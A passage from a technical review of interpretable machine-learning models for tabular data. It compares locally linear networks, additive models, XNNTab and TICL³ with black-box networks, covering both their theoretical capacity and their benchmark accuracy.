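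A black box does not always have a large estimation error, however. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a class of models can have an enormous VC dimension but little effective capacity on the kind of data that occurs in practice. Very large networks sometimes predict well even though they have more than enough parameters to memorise their training data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* and conclude that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how well a model will predict.

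Problems with almost no noise can favour the black box further. If a class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound on its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of the usual √(d/m). Take m = 100,000 examples, a black-box class with capacity d = 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect model, and a restricted class with d = 100 that doesn't. Ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 for the black box and √(100/100,000) ≈ 0.03 for the restricted class, so the black box has the lower bound despite having ten times the capacity. This agrees with Rudin's view that vision and language are different.

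All of this assumes that new cases resemble the training data. Lin and colleagues study what happens when they don't, for example when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital trained. They suppose that the true relationship consists of a linear part, which is the same in both places, and a nonlinear part, which is g_s at the first hospital and g_t at the second. A flexible model learns both parts at the first hospital, and a linear model learns only the linear part. At the second hospital, the flexible model's mean squared error minus the linear model's is

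‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩,

where ‖g_s‖² is the average square of the old nonlinear part and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the old and new ones. If the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape but only a fraction a of its strength, the difference equals (1 − 2a)‖g_s‖². The linear model is therefore better whenever the pattern loses more than half its strength. A bend in the effect of age that is 40 per cent as strong at the second hospital is better left out, and one that is 60 per cent as strong is worth keeping.

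An ordinary comparison wouldn't show this advantage, because its test cases come from the same source as the training data. But the advantage applies to plain linear models, and only when the unstable part of the relationship is nonlinear. A locally linear network can learn the same curve by varying its coefficients with age, so it doesn't automatically have the advantage.

Deliberate tampering with the inputs is a harsher test. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that sparse rule lists can be very fragile. If each rule tests a single yes/no feature, an attacker who can change one feature per case can sharply raise the error on most datasets. An owner with many equally accurate models can switch to another after an attack, but releasing many of them reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues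 also cite evidence that wider, more complex networks tend to be more vulnerable, so the result doesn't count specifically against interpretable models.

### A good simple model can be hard to find

Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise, as Rudin concedes. The three-part rules of Dziugaite and colleagues are an extreme case, because searching for them directly is impractical. A long list of clauses can replace such a rule, but it needs far more data. With n features, the number of examples that guarantees a good result grows in proportion to 3n for the direct search and n³ for the list. For 20 features, these values are 60 and 8,000, so the list needs roughly a hundred times as much data. Restricting the model to short rules would therefore lower the estimation error if the direct search were practical.

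That is a worst case, and real problems are often easier. CORELS took under a minute to find its three rules for the Florida data and prove that no other list did better on its criterion. The criterion is the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces training error by at least one percentage point. Another algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds scorecards with whole-number points, like those doctors use, in a few minutes when the number of variables is moderate.

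Finding every good model is much harder than finding one. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that computing the full set of good models, called the Rashomon set, still takes immense memory and time, even for small decision trees. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, regularly recovers almost the whole set with a small fraction of that memory and time. More flexible interpretable models are also slow to fit. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the more expressive methods, including additive ones, all needed far more computing time.

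Most of these difficulties come from discrete choices, such as which rule to add or where to split a tree. A network with a built-in formula avoids many of them, because gradient descent can train the formula together with the rest of the network. This difference also means the theory of Rashomon sets, which researchers have tested mainly on trees and linear models, is only indirect evidence about such networks. How much accuracy these networks lose depends first on how many functions their formulas exclude.

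## How much each built-in formula limits what a network can learn

Each prediction of a locally linear network is a weighted sum of the inputs, but the network can represent almost any function because the coefficient of one feature can depend on all the others. A purely additive model is more limited because each of its terms depends on one feature alone. On some simple problems, the best additive model does no better than predicting the average every time.

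### Weighted sums with changing coefficients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which uses the same coefficients for every case, and let a deep network choose new ones for each input. The simplest version of their self-explaining network is

f(x) = θ(x)·x = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θ_M(x)x_M,

where θ(x) is the deep network's output. For a loan applicant, the income term is income times a coefficient that may depend on age, debts and everything else in the application. For images they replaced the raw pixels x with a short list of learned concepts h(x), such as types of pen stroke, which gives f(x) = θ(x)·h(x).

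IMN, the model of Kadra and colleagues, keeps the raw features. Its deep part is a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as the weights of another model. For a numerical target, the hypernetwork, with parameters φ, produces the list w(x; φ), which contains a coefficient for each feature and an intercept, and the prediction ŷ is the weighted sum of the features plus the intercept. For classification it produces a separate set of coefficients for each class c. Each set gives a score z_c, and the probability of class c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Training looks for the φ that minimises

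Σₙ [ L(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ‖w(xₙ; φ)‖₁ ].

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It is meant to push many coefficients towards zero so that an explanation involves few features. Kadra and colleagues standardised the features and interpreted w_j·x_j as the contribution of feature j.

### Why the form alone excludes almost nothing

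Take any target function f, however complicated, and any input x other than zero. Choose the coefficients

w(x) = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Then w(x)·x = f(x)·‖x‖²/‖x‖² = f(x), so the weighted sum reproduces f exactly. If f equals 6 at x = (2, 3), for example, the coefficients are 12/13 and 18/13, and 2 × 12/13 + 3 × 18/13 = 6. The one exception is x = 0, where a weighted sum without an intercept is always zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accordingly describe the unconstrained model as nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable".

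Even this exception doesn't apply to IMN, because its intercept also depends on the input. The hypernetwork can set every coefficient to zero and put f(x) in the intercept, so a black box with the same backbone is a special case of IMN. The subset argument usually favours the black box, but here it guarantees that the best possible IMN is at least as good as the best possible black box. Training may still fail to find that model, and the L1 penalty may lead to a different one. But if IMN does worse than a black box with the same backbone, the cause isn't a limit on the functions its weighted sum can represent.

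Both constructions produce useless explanations. The first always gives the most credit to the feature with the largest value, even if f ignores that feature. The second puts everything in the intercept, so no feature appears to matter. Ji and colleagues therefore describe these networks by the weighted sum and the constraints on its coefficients. They warn that unconstrained coefficients may conceal interactions between features. Any loss of capacity has to come from the constraints, which may require the coefficients to be stable, sparse or shared between cases.

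### Additive models and the product of two features

The form of additive models limits what they can learn. In the neural additive models of Agarwal and colleagues, each feature has its own network, with either three hidden layers or one wide layer of 1,024 units. Each network receives only its own feature, so making it larger can't let the model learn interactions between features.

In principle, the effect of a single feature can take almost any shape. But Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks smoothed over a jagged one-feature pattern, even though the networks were large enough to represent it. They designed a unit called ExU that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w, so that modest weights can produce very steep slopes. These units make jagged functions easier to learn, but they don't enlarge the set of functions the model can represent.

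Interactions are a harder limit. Suppose that y = x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. For any function f₁ of the first feature,

E[x₁x₂·f₁(x₁)] = E[x₁·f₁(x₁)]·E[x₂] = 0,

where E means the average over all cases. The same holds for any function of x₂ and for any constant. The target is therefore uncorrelated with every additive model A, whose mean squared error is

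E[(x₁x₂ − A)²] = E[x₁²x₂²] + E[A²].

An additive model, which sums a separate function of each input, explains the least when the target has no additive part. For example, suppose y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have mean zero. The best additive model then predicts zero for every case and explains none of the variation in y, however much data it has. A locally linear network, which multiplies each input by a coefficient that can depend on all the inputs, can fit y exactly, for instance with the coefficients w(x) = (x₂, 0).

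The example is a worst case, because the features average zero. If both have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the same product can be written as

x₁x₂ = 9 + 3(x₁ − 3) + 3(x₂ − 3) + (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 3).

An additive model can represent everything except the last term, which accounts for 1/19 of the variance, or about 5 per cent. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call this term a pure interaction effect, meaning variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain. Its size depends on both the data and the formula. A change of scale can also remove it. For example, if both features are always positive, the logarithm of their product is log x₁ + log x₂, which is additive.

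Adding a function of both features, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), lets the model fit this example exactly, as well as the earlier one in which a case is positive when exactly one of two features is true. People can still read such a term as a heat map. Agarwal and colleagues left pairwise terms out to keep their study simple, but they note that older tree-based additive models include up to ten important pairs, chosen by checking what the single-feature terms fail to explain. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, so a readable model can include only some of them. The calculation above also shows that pairwise terms can't capture any of the product of three independent zero-mean features.

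Pairwise terms make the explanation ambiguous, however. Lengerich and colleagues point out that effects can move between the single-feature and pairwise functions without changing any prediction. For instance,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − x₁ − x₂ − 1.

Neither feature has an effect of its own in the version on the left, but each appears to lower the outcome in the version on the right. The proposed remedy is to require the pairwise function to average zero along every row and column of its heat map, and to move any nonzero averages into the single-feature functions. For independent features that average zero, this selects the version on the left. The averages depend on how the cases are distributed, so the same model can have different explanations in two populations.

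### Several explanations for one prediction

Locally linear networks have a worse form of this problem. At x = (2, 3), the product is 6, and a network can reach it in many ways:

| Coefficients at (2, 3) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Each row comes from a rule that gives y exactly for every input. The three rules set the coefficients to (x₂, 0), (0, x₁) and (x₂/2, x₁/2). Because their predictions are identical, no amount of data on y can show which explanation is right.

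Among coefficients that give the same output, IMN's L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value, which here means (0, 2). The penalty therefore favors some coefficients over others for reasons that have little to do with y. The intercept acts as a feature whose value is always 1, so if every real feature lies between −1 and 1, the explanation with the lowest penalty puts all the weight on the intercept.

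Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues observed this failure in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026). They trained IMN on 2,000 cases of y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, then examined its coefficients for one arbitrarily chosen test case, with x₁ ≈ −0.10 and x₂ ≈ −0.33. The true slopes there are 1 + x₂ for x₁ and 1 + x₁ for x₂.

| | True value | IMN | IMN with fidelity penalty |
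|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Slope for x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope for x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on the test set | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

IMN's predictions were close to the best that the noise allowed, but its coefficients implied that neither feature mattered. Hammer and colleagues blame the L1 penalty, although their example doesn't quite show why. For y = x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 4), they warn of the coefficients (7, 0), which give the correct output of 14. But the penalty is larger for these coefficients, which sum to 7, than for the true ones, (1, 3), which sum to 4. It is smaller still for (0, 3.5), which also give 14 but hide the effect of x₁.

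Their fidelity penalty, in the last column, tests whether a case's linear rule also works for similar cases. During training, they create artificial neighbours by interpolating between the case and similar ones. They apply the case's coefficients to each neighbour and penalise the squared difference between the result and the network's actual output there. In this experiment, the penalty restored the slopes and barely changed the error. Replacing the plain MLP backbone with TabResNet cut the error from 0.0444 to 0.0244. They used a single random seed, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating its usual effect.

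### What stability costs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already proposed a penalty for the same purpose. A coefficient is easiest to interpret if it equals the slope of the prediction, the rate at which the output changes with the feature. But when a feature changes, the coefficients change too. With the coefficients (x₂, 0), the product rule appears to give x₂ no effect at (2, 3), although the true slopes there are 3 and 2. For raw features their penalty is the size of this mismatch,

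L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes. In the example it equals 2. The network minimises L_y + λL_θ, where L_y is the prediction loss and λ sets how much stability counts. If the network also learns its concepts, the loss has a third term, which rewards concepts from which the original input can be reconstructed.

Whether this penalty excludes any functions depends on the intercept. Without one, the mismatch can be zero everywhere only if f(x) = x·∇f(x), which limits the network to functions that double when all the inputs double. This excludes the product of two features, which quadruples. If the intercept can vary freely with the input, the network can represent the product with no mismatch. At inputs of 2 and 3, for example, it can use the true slopes, 3 and 2, and an intercept of −6, giving 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 − 6 = 6. The same method works for any smooth function, so the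 penalty then excludes none of them.

The network can learn fewer functions when each case's rule must also hold for nearby cases. The rule for (2, 3) gives 11 at (3, 4), where the product is 12, and the error grows with distance. Hammer and colleagues' penalty increases with such errors, so weighting it heavily favours functions that curve less. If each case's rule had to be exact for every other case, the network could learn only a plain linear model.

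The measured effects on accuracy were small and went in both directions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network classified 99.11 per cent of the test images correctly with λ = 0 and 98.7 per cent with λ = 1, the heaviest penalty they tried. The network they used for their illustrations scored 99.03 per cent. Because only the penalty changed, this comparison isolates the effect of enforcing stability on accuracy. On data about reoffending and breast cancer, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as λ varied, but the penalty often raised accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. Similarly, Hammer and colleagues found on seven real tables that moderate fidelity penalties generally improved accuracy and very heavy ones eventually reduced it.

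The original IMN has no stability penalty, but Kadra and colleagues argue that it still learns similar rules for similar cases. They tested this on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, which no straight line can separate. IMN classified every point correctly. They then took the linear rule it had generated for each point and used it to classify that point's nearest neighbours, drawn from both classes. The rule's accuracy was 0.84 with 10 neighbours, 0.78 with 50, and 0.77 with both 100 and 200.

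This shows that the coefficients hadn't collapsed into the intercept, since a rule that ignored the features would put all the neighbours in one class and get about half of them right. But even among the closest neighbours, the rule misclassified roughly one in six. Some of these errors may involve points that aren't very close, because a point in the middle of one moon has no near neighbours in the other. The test also checks only which side of a line each point falls on, so the rules could do well even if their slopes were inaccurate.

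### Sparse and shared coefficients

Sparsity may not limit what a network can learn if the network can use different features for each case. A single non-zero coefficient, w_j = f(x)/x_j, reproduces any output f(x) as long as x_j isn't zero. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020), in *Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models*, came close to this extreme in an experiment on distinguishing the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their network received the whole image as input, but its prediction was a weighted sum of only 49 coarse pixels. With one non-zero coefficient per image, its accuracy was 0.994, against 0.992 for an ordinary network with almost the same architecture. Ordinary linear models restricted to one pixel scored about 0.52.

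The single coefficient worked so well because the deep network had already classified the image. Pixel brightness is never negative, so the network could encode the class in the coefficient's sign and needed only to pick a pixel that wasn't black. The explanation identifies a patch of the image but doesn't show how the network recognised the digit. On two of three text datasets, the sparse model was less accurate than the ordinary network, for reasons Yoshikawa and Iwata couldn't readily explain. Training was also harder with one coefficient, because the error signal reached only the part of the network that produced that coefficient. They solved this by starting with about ten coefficients and reducing the number later.

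Limits on the values of the coefficients can be more restrictive than limits on their number. One constraint that Ji and colleagues list, which comes from attention mechanisms, requires the coefficients to be non-negative and add up to one. If the features are single numbers and the weighted sum is the final output, the prediction is a weighted average of the features. It can't exceed the largest of them, so the input (2, 3) can never produce 6. NeuralBeta's last layer limits the network in a different way, by requiring the estimate to be the solution of a regression on past returns.

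The most direct way to restrict a model is to make cases share coefficients. Ordinary linear regression is the extreme, because it uses one set of coefficients for every case. *A Locally Adaptive Interpretable Regression* (2020) describes a compromise called LoAIR. It first runs an ordinary regression, and a neural network then adjusts each coefficient for each case, but only within the coefficient's confidence interval. The width of that interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so with a hundred times as much data the coefficients can move only a tenth as far, even though the extra data could support a more flexible model.

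Neighbouring cases can also share a rule. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, approximate a large pretrained network by fitting a rule to the neighbours of each new case. Their bound on the error grows with the size of the neighbourhood.

### Fixed weights on learned features

XNNTab uses the same coefficients for every case, yet it can represent far more than linear regression because it learns the features that it adds up. In the design of Elhadri and colleagues, the MLP's last hidden layer turns each case into a list of numbers, h, and the sparse autoencoder converts h into a longer list of features, s, and back again:

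s = ReLU(Mh + b), ĥ = Mᵀs.

Here M is a table of learned weights, Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of learned constants. The training loss penalises differences between ĥ and h, as well as large values in s, which should make most features zero for any one case. Once both networks are trained, Elhadri and colleagues freeze everything except the MLP's output weights, W, and retrain these to predict from ĥ. Since Wĥ = WMᵀs, they then combine W and Mᵀ into a single table of weights, W′ = WMᵀ. The score for each class is then a weighted sum of the features in s, and anyone can inspect the weights.

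If the autoencoder reconstructs h perfectly, XNNTab can make the same predictions as the MLP. Perfect reconstruction is possible whenever s is at least twice as long as h, because the autoencoder can then give each number in h one feature for its positive part and another for its negative part, using h = ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h). The weighted sum therefore doesn't have to limit what XNNTab can represent compared with the MLP. XNNTab loses capacity only if the pressure for sparsity makes the autoencoder discard information needed for the prediction.

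A perfect copy of this kind would be no easier to read than the original hidden layer, so XNNTab's interpretability depends on how sparse its features are. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that about 30 of 64 features were active for a typical person in a census dataset, and that several of the rules describing them were redundant. In the later version, the average number of active features ranged from 3.3 on a spam dataset to 115 on Covertype. The Covertype rules have 2.2 conditions on average, so fully explaining one prediction could require about 250 conditions.

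The rules also only partly describe the features. In 15 examples from the census data, each rule covered between 24 and 82 per cent of the cases that strongly activated its feature. For some features the rule-learning program found no rule, but XNNTab still includes those features in the weighted sum.

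## Test accuracy on tabular data

On tabular data, interpretable networks with flexible built-in formulas have scored between zero and about 1.5 percentage points lower in accuracy than black-box networks from the same family. Additive models do worse more regularly, especially when the target is a number, when features interact strongly, or when the competitor is one of the newest pretrained networks. This pattern is consistent with how much each formula limits the network's capacity.

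### Networks tested against their own backbones

Kadra and colleagues compared IMN with TabResNet on 35 classification datasets with 690 to 539,383 rows and 5 to 7,201 features. They ranked the models on each dataset by AUROC. IMN ranked significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees. It also beat TabNet, a network that uses attention to choose features for each case. IMN's average rank did not differ significantly from TabResNet's or CatBoost's.

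That last result leaves room for a larger gap than it might seem to. The test they used, the Nemenyi test, calls two average ranks different only if they are further apart than

q·√(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a constant, about 2.73 for five methods at the usual 5 per cent level. With five methods and 35 datasets the threshold is 1.03. If TabResNet had finished exactly one place ahead of IMN on all 35 datasets, the test would still have reported no significant difference. Ranks also ignore the size of a gap, so a loss of 0.001 counts as much as a loss of 0.1.

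The stronger reason to believe that IMN loses little accuracy is that its formula can represent any function. Judging by training time, IMN was also no harder to train than TabResNet, with a median of 192 seconds against 252. The two took about equally long to make predictions.

For XNNTab the size of the gap is known. Elhadri and colleagues report macro-F1 for XNNTab and an ordinary MLP on seven datasets, including Covertype:

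| Dataset | Rows | MLP | XNNTab | XNNTab minus MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.796 | 0.795 | −0.001 | 0.815 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 10,000 | 0.751 | 0.752 | +0.001 | 0.750 |
| Credit (loan applicants) | 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.700 | +0.007 | 0.716 |
| Spambase (email) | 4,601 | 0.945 | 0.948 | +0.003 | 0.957 |
| Covertype (forest) | 581,012 | 0.870 | 0.878 | +0.008 | 0.942 |
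| Gesture (hand movements) | 9,873 | 0.632 | 0.634 | +0.002 | 0.638 |
| Car (evaluations) | 1,728 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.000 | 0.974 |

XNNTab scored higher than the MLP on five datasets, lower on one and the same on one, with an average lead of 0.003. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as five to one about 22 per cent of the time, so the lead may well be luck. Retraining XNNTab's output weights could also explain a small gain. XGBoost beat XNNTab on six of the seven datasets, and its average lead over all seven was 0.019. It beat the plain MLP by more, both on average (0.021) and on Covertype alone.

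In the same experiments, the benefit of a flexible model varied widely between datasets. On the car data, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XNNTab, a neural network, scored 0.955. On the 1,000 loan applicants, XNNTab did no better than logistic regression (0.700 against 0.701).

A third comparison uses a formula that refers to past cases rather than features. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, started from TabICL, a tabular foundation model, meaning a network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new one from labelled examples given as context. TabICL converts each case into 512 numbers, and a small MLP turns those numbers into a prediction. The new model, KernelICL, replaces this MLP with a weighted average of the training labels,

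ŷ = w₁y₁ + … + w_n·y_n,

in which training case i has a larger weight wᵢ the more similar its 512 numbers are to those of the new case. A doctor could then look up the earlier patients on whom a prediction depends.

Miftachov and colleagues also used the same procedure to retrain TabICL with an MLP output, to isolate the effect of the formula. On 55 datasets with two classes, the MLP version averaged 82.91 per cent accuracy. Three versions of KernelICL, which measure similarity in different ways, scored between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent, at most 0.12 points lower.

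At that accuracy, however, the averages are hard to inspect because they spread the weight over many cases. Miftachov and colleagues measured this spread with the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), which equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally. For one of the most accurate versions, perplexity averaged about 29 per cent of the training set, which would be about 2,900 cases out of 10,000. The formula itself barely reduced accuracy, but limiting it to the five most similar cases, few enough for a person to check, lowered accuracy to 81.28 per cent, 1.6 points below the MLP version.

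### TICL³: a linear rule for each new case

TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines a newer foundation model, TabICLv2, with linear rules that refer to the original features. It keeps TabICLv2's weights fixed and uses the network as a teacher and a search tool.

The procedure first splits the training rows into five parts. TabICLv2 predicts the classes of the rows in each part using the other four parts as context, so the context never includes the label of the row being predicted. For each row, TICL³ stores the predicted class probabilities and the list of numbers that TabICLv2 uses internally to represent the row.

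Next, TICL³ fits one shared linear model to the stored probabilities of all the rows, to capture effects that hold across the whole table. The fit minimises the squared error plus an elastic-net penalty, which discourages large coefficients by combining an L1 penalty like IMN's with the sum of the squared coefficients.

For each new case, TICL³ finds the 400 training rows whose internal representations (lists of numbers) are most similar to the new case's. It measures similarity as sᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and weights each row in proportion to exp(sᵢ/0.1), so a row whose similarity is 0.1 higher counts 2.7 times as much. TICL³ then fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on these 400 rows.

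The final rule adds the two models together. If z is the list of features, P and p are the shared coefficients and intercept, and D and d are the local corrections, the class scores are

(P + D)ᵀz + (p + d).

If the shared model adds 0.03 to an applicant's default score for each late payment and the local correction adds another 0.02, the rule for that applicant adds 0.05 per late payment. TICL³ then limits the scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. TabICLv2 supplies the targets and selects the neighbours but doesn't make the prediction, and the coefficients don't explain the targets or the choice of neighbours.

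Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy, with the number of datasets in brackets. RealMLP is a modern MLP for tabular data, NAM is the neural additive model, and EBM is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from trees.

| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
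| TabICLv2 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| TICL³ | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| CatBoost | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| RealMLP | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.816 |
| EBM | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| NAM | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.738 | 0.780 |

TICL³, a model with readable coefficients, trailed TabICLv2, the black box it was built on, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. It was more accurate than CatBoost, a strong black box from another family, in 266 of the 386 tests.

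In the table, TabICLv2 averaged the results of four or eight passes over the data and TICL³ used a single pass, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. When Eisenberg and colleagues ran TabICLv2 with a single pass on CC-18, it scored 0.8710 to TICL³'s 0.8557, so the linear rule lowered the score by about 1.5 points. With eight passes TabICLv2 scored 0.8735, so averaging accounts for only a small part of the full gap.

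Much of the remaining loss in accuracy depends on how many cases have to share a rule. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the local correction on ten of the datasets, so that every case used the same linear model, accuracy fell from 89.90 to 76.13 per cent. Reducing the neighbourhood from 400 rows to 30 raised accuracy by 1.29 points. A faster version with 30 neighbours scored 0.8609 on CC-18, narrowing the gap to the single-pass TabICLv2 to one point.

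This is the pattern to expect if sharing coefficients limits the model. Nearly all of the accuracy came from the local rules, which vary from case to case. On their own they scored 90.18 per cent, slightly more than when combined with the shared model. The shared model was useful mainly because the local rules often had only zero coefficients and so offered no explanation.

All these results come from small samples. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows and 400 test rows from each dataset, so a neighbourhood of 400 is at least a quarter of the training data. More rows could widen or narrow the gap. The 400 nearest neighbours would be more alike, which would make a linear rule more accurate, but TabICLv2 would also have more examples to learn from.

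Eisenberg and colleagues also tested the models on 119 TALENT datasets with numerical targets. They divided the RMSE by the standard deviation of the target, so always predicting the average would score about 1. TICL³ scored 0.515 and the single-pass TabICLv2 scored 0.482, so the linear rule's error was about 7 per cent larger. TICL³ did better than CatBoost (0.537) and much better than EBM (0.601) or ridge regression (0.702), a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients.

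### Neural additive models against other networks

Neural additive models have done worse than locally linear networks in direct tests. Kadra and colleagues could run them on only 18 of their 35 datasets, because the official program doesn't handle more than two classes. On those 18, the additive models ranked significantly below IMN, a locally linear network. With six methods and 18 datasets, a difference in average rank has to be about 1.8 places to be significant, so the gap was at least that large. But both models are interpretable and they have different backbones, so the result doesn't measure how much accuracy either loses by being interpretable.

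In the scores of Eisenberg and colleagues, NAM, an additive network, trailed both unrestricted networks on all four benchmarks. It trailed RealMLP by 1.9 points on CC-18, 0.3 on TabArena-Lite, 1.6 on TALENT and 0.8 on BeyondArena. It trailed FT-Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to table columns, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The networks were trained on at most 1,600 rows.

These gaps may exaggerate the effect of the additive formula, because RealMLP differs from NAM in much more than its ability to combine features. EBM is also additive, apart from a limited number of feature pairs, but it beat NAM on all four collections and RealMLP on two. Some of NAM's deficit therefore comes from its lack of feature pairs, the difficulty of training many small networks, or both.

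A similar effect of sample size appears in a much larger but less controlled body of evidence. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) collected 143 papers comparing the two kinds of model on 430 real datasets. Neither kind was consistently better by RMSE, R² (the share of variance explained) or AUC. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, while additive models remained competitive on small ones.

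The advantage of neural networks also shrank over the years. Each paper used its own networks, tuning and datasets, so this could reflect better additive models, better experiments or a change in the problems researchers studied. The finding on sample size deserves more confidence because it agrees with the theory that restricting a model helps less as data grows, while the harm to its accuracy remains.

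### Explainable boosting machines against boosted trees

The cleanest test of the additive restriction uses a model that is not a neural network, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM goes through the features in turn, each time adding a small tree that uses only the current feature and is fitted to correct the errors of the model so far. After many rounds, the trees for each feature add up to a curve that a person can read. The EBM then does the same for a limited number of feature pairs.

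LightGBM is a boosted-tree method like XGBoost, and each of its trees can use any number of features. If each tree used at most two, their sum would be an additive model with pairwise terms, like EBM. The main difference between EBM and LightGBM is therefore the limit on interactions, though the two programs also grow their trees differently.

TabArena, the benchmark of Erickson and colleagues, includes both. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce its rankings as they stood in October 2026, with 99 entries and 51 datasets. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every dataset serves as a match between each pair of models, and the more accurate model wins. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A beats B is

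1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 points to ten wins for every loss. TabArena fixes the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

In the table below, EBM and LightGBM are ensembles of tuned models. LimiX-2, a tabular foundation model, ran with its default settings.

| | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
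|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| Expected share of wins, EBM against LightGBM | 29% | 34% | 11% |

So the additive restriction does reduce accuracy on these datasets, and it does so much more when the target is numerical. EBM should still beat LightGBM on about one classification dataset in three, but on only about one regression dataset in nine. The regression figure is uncertain because it rests on 13 datasets and EBM's error bar extends 190 points downwards.

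Elo ratings depend on which model wins, not by how much, so a model that always lost narrowly would have a very low rating. TabArena also publishes each model's average gap to the best method on each dataset. This gap was 20.6 per cent for EBM and 17.1 per cent for LightGBM, so the two are much closer on this measure than in their Elo ratings. In classification, the gap was 22.1 per cent for EBM and 19.3 per cent for LightGBM, and in regression it was 16.4 and 10.6 per cent.

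Other studies of additive models have had more favourable results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that black boxes predict better, using a new generation of additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but notes that the study used a narrow selection of datasets. No other additive model in the study was both more accurate and more interpretable than EBM or than IGANN, which learns its curves with neural networks.

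Kruschel's conclusion and the TabArena ratings are compatible. A restricted model can be less accurate than LightGBM on seven datasets out of ten, yet on most of them the difference can be too small for a bank or hospital to notice. A collection made up mostly of small tables with two classes will also favour additive models more than one with many regression problems.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that richer additive models can close more of the gap. Its model, CoGA²M, is built from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and includes interactions between features. On the TALENT benchmark, it ranked in the top third among 29 comparison methods for regression and 32 for classification. Although the model's name refers to pairwise terms, its design also allows interactions among three or more features, which are harder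 to interpret.

### Regression, large samples and interactions

The difference between regression and classification also appears when researchers compare interpretable models only with one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested nine methods on 137 real regression tables and seven methods on 79 real two-class classification tables, with up to 50 tuning trials per method on each split. The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, but it does show where the choice of formula matters.

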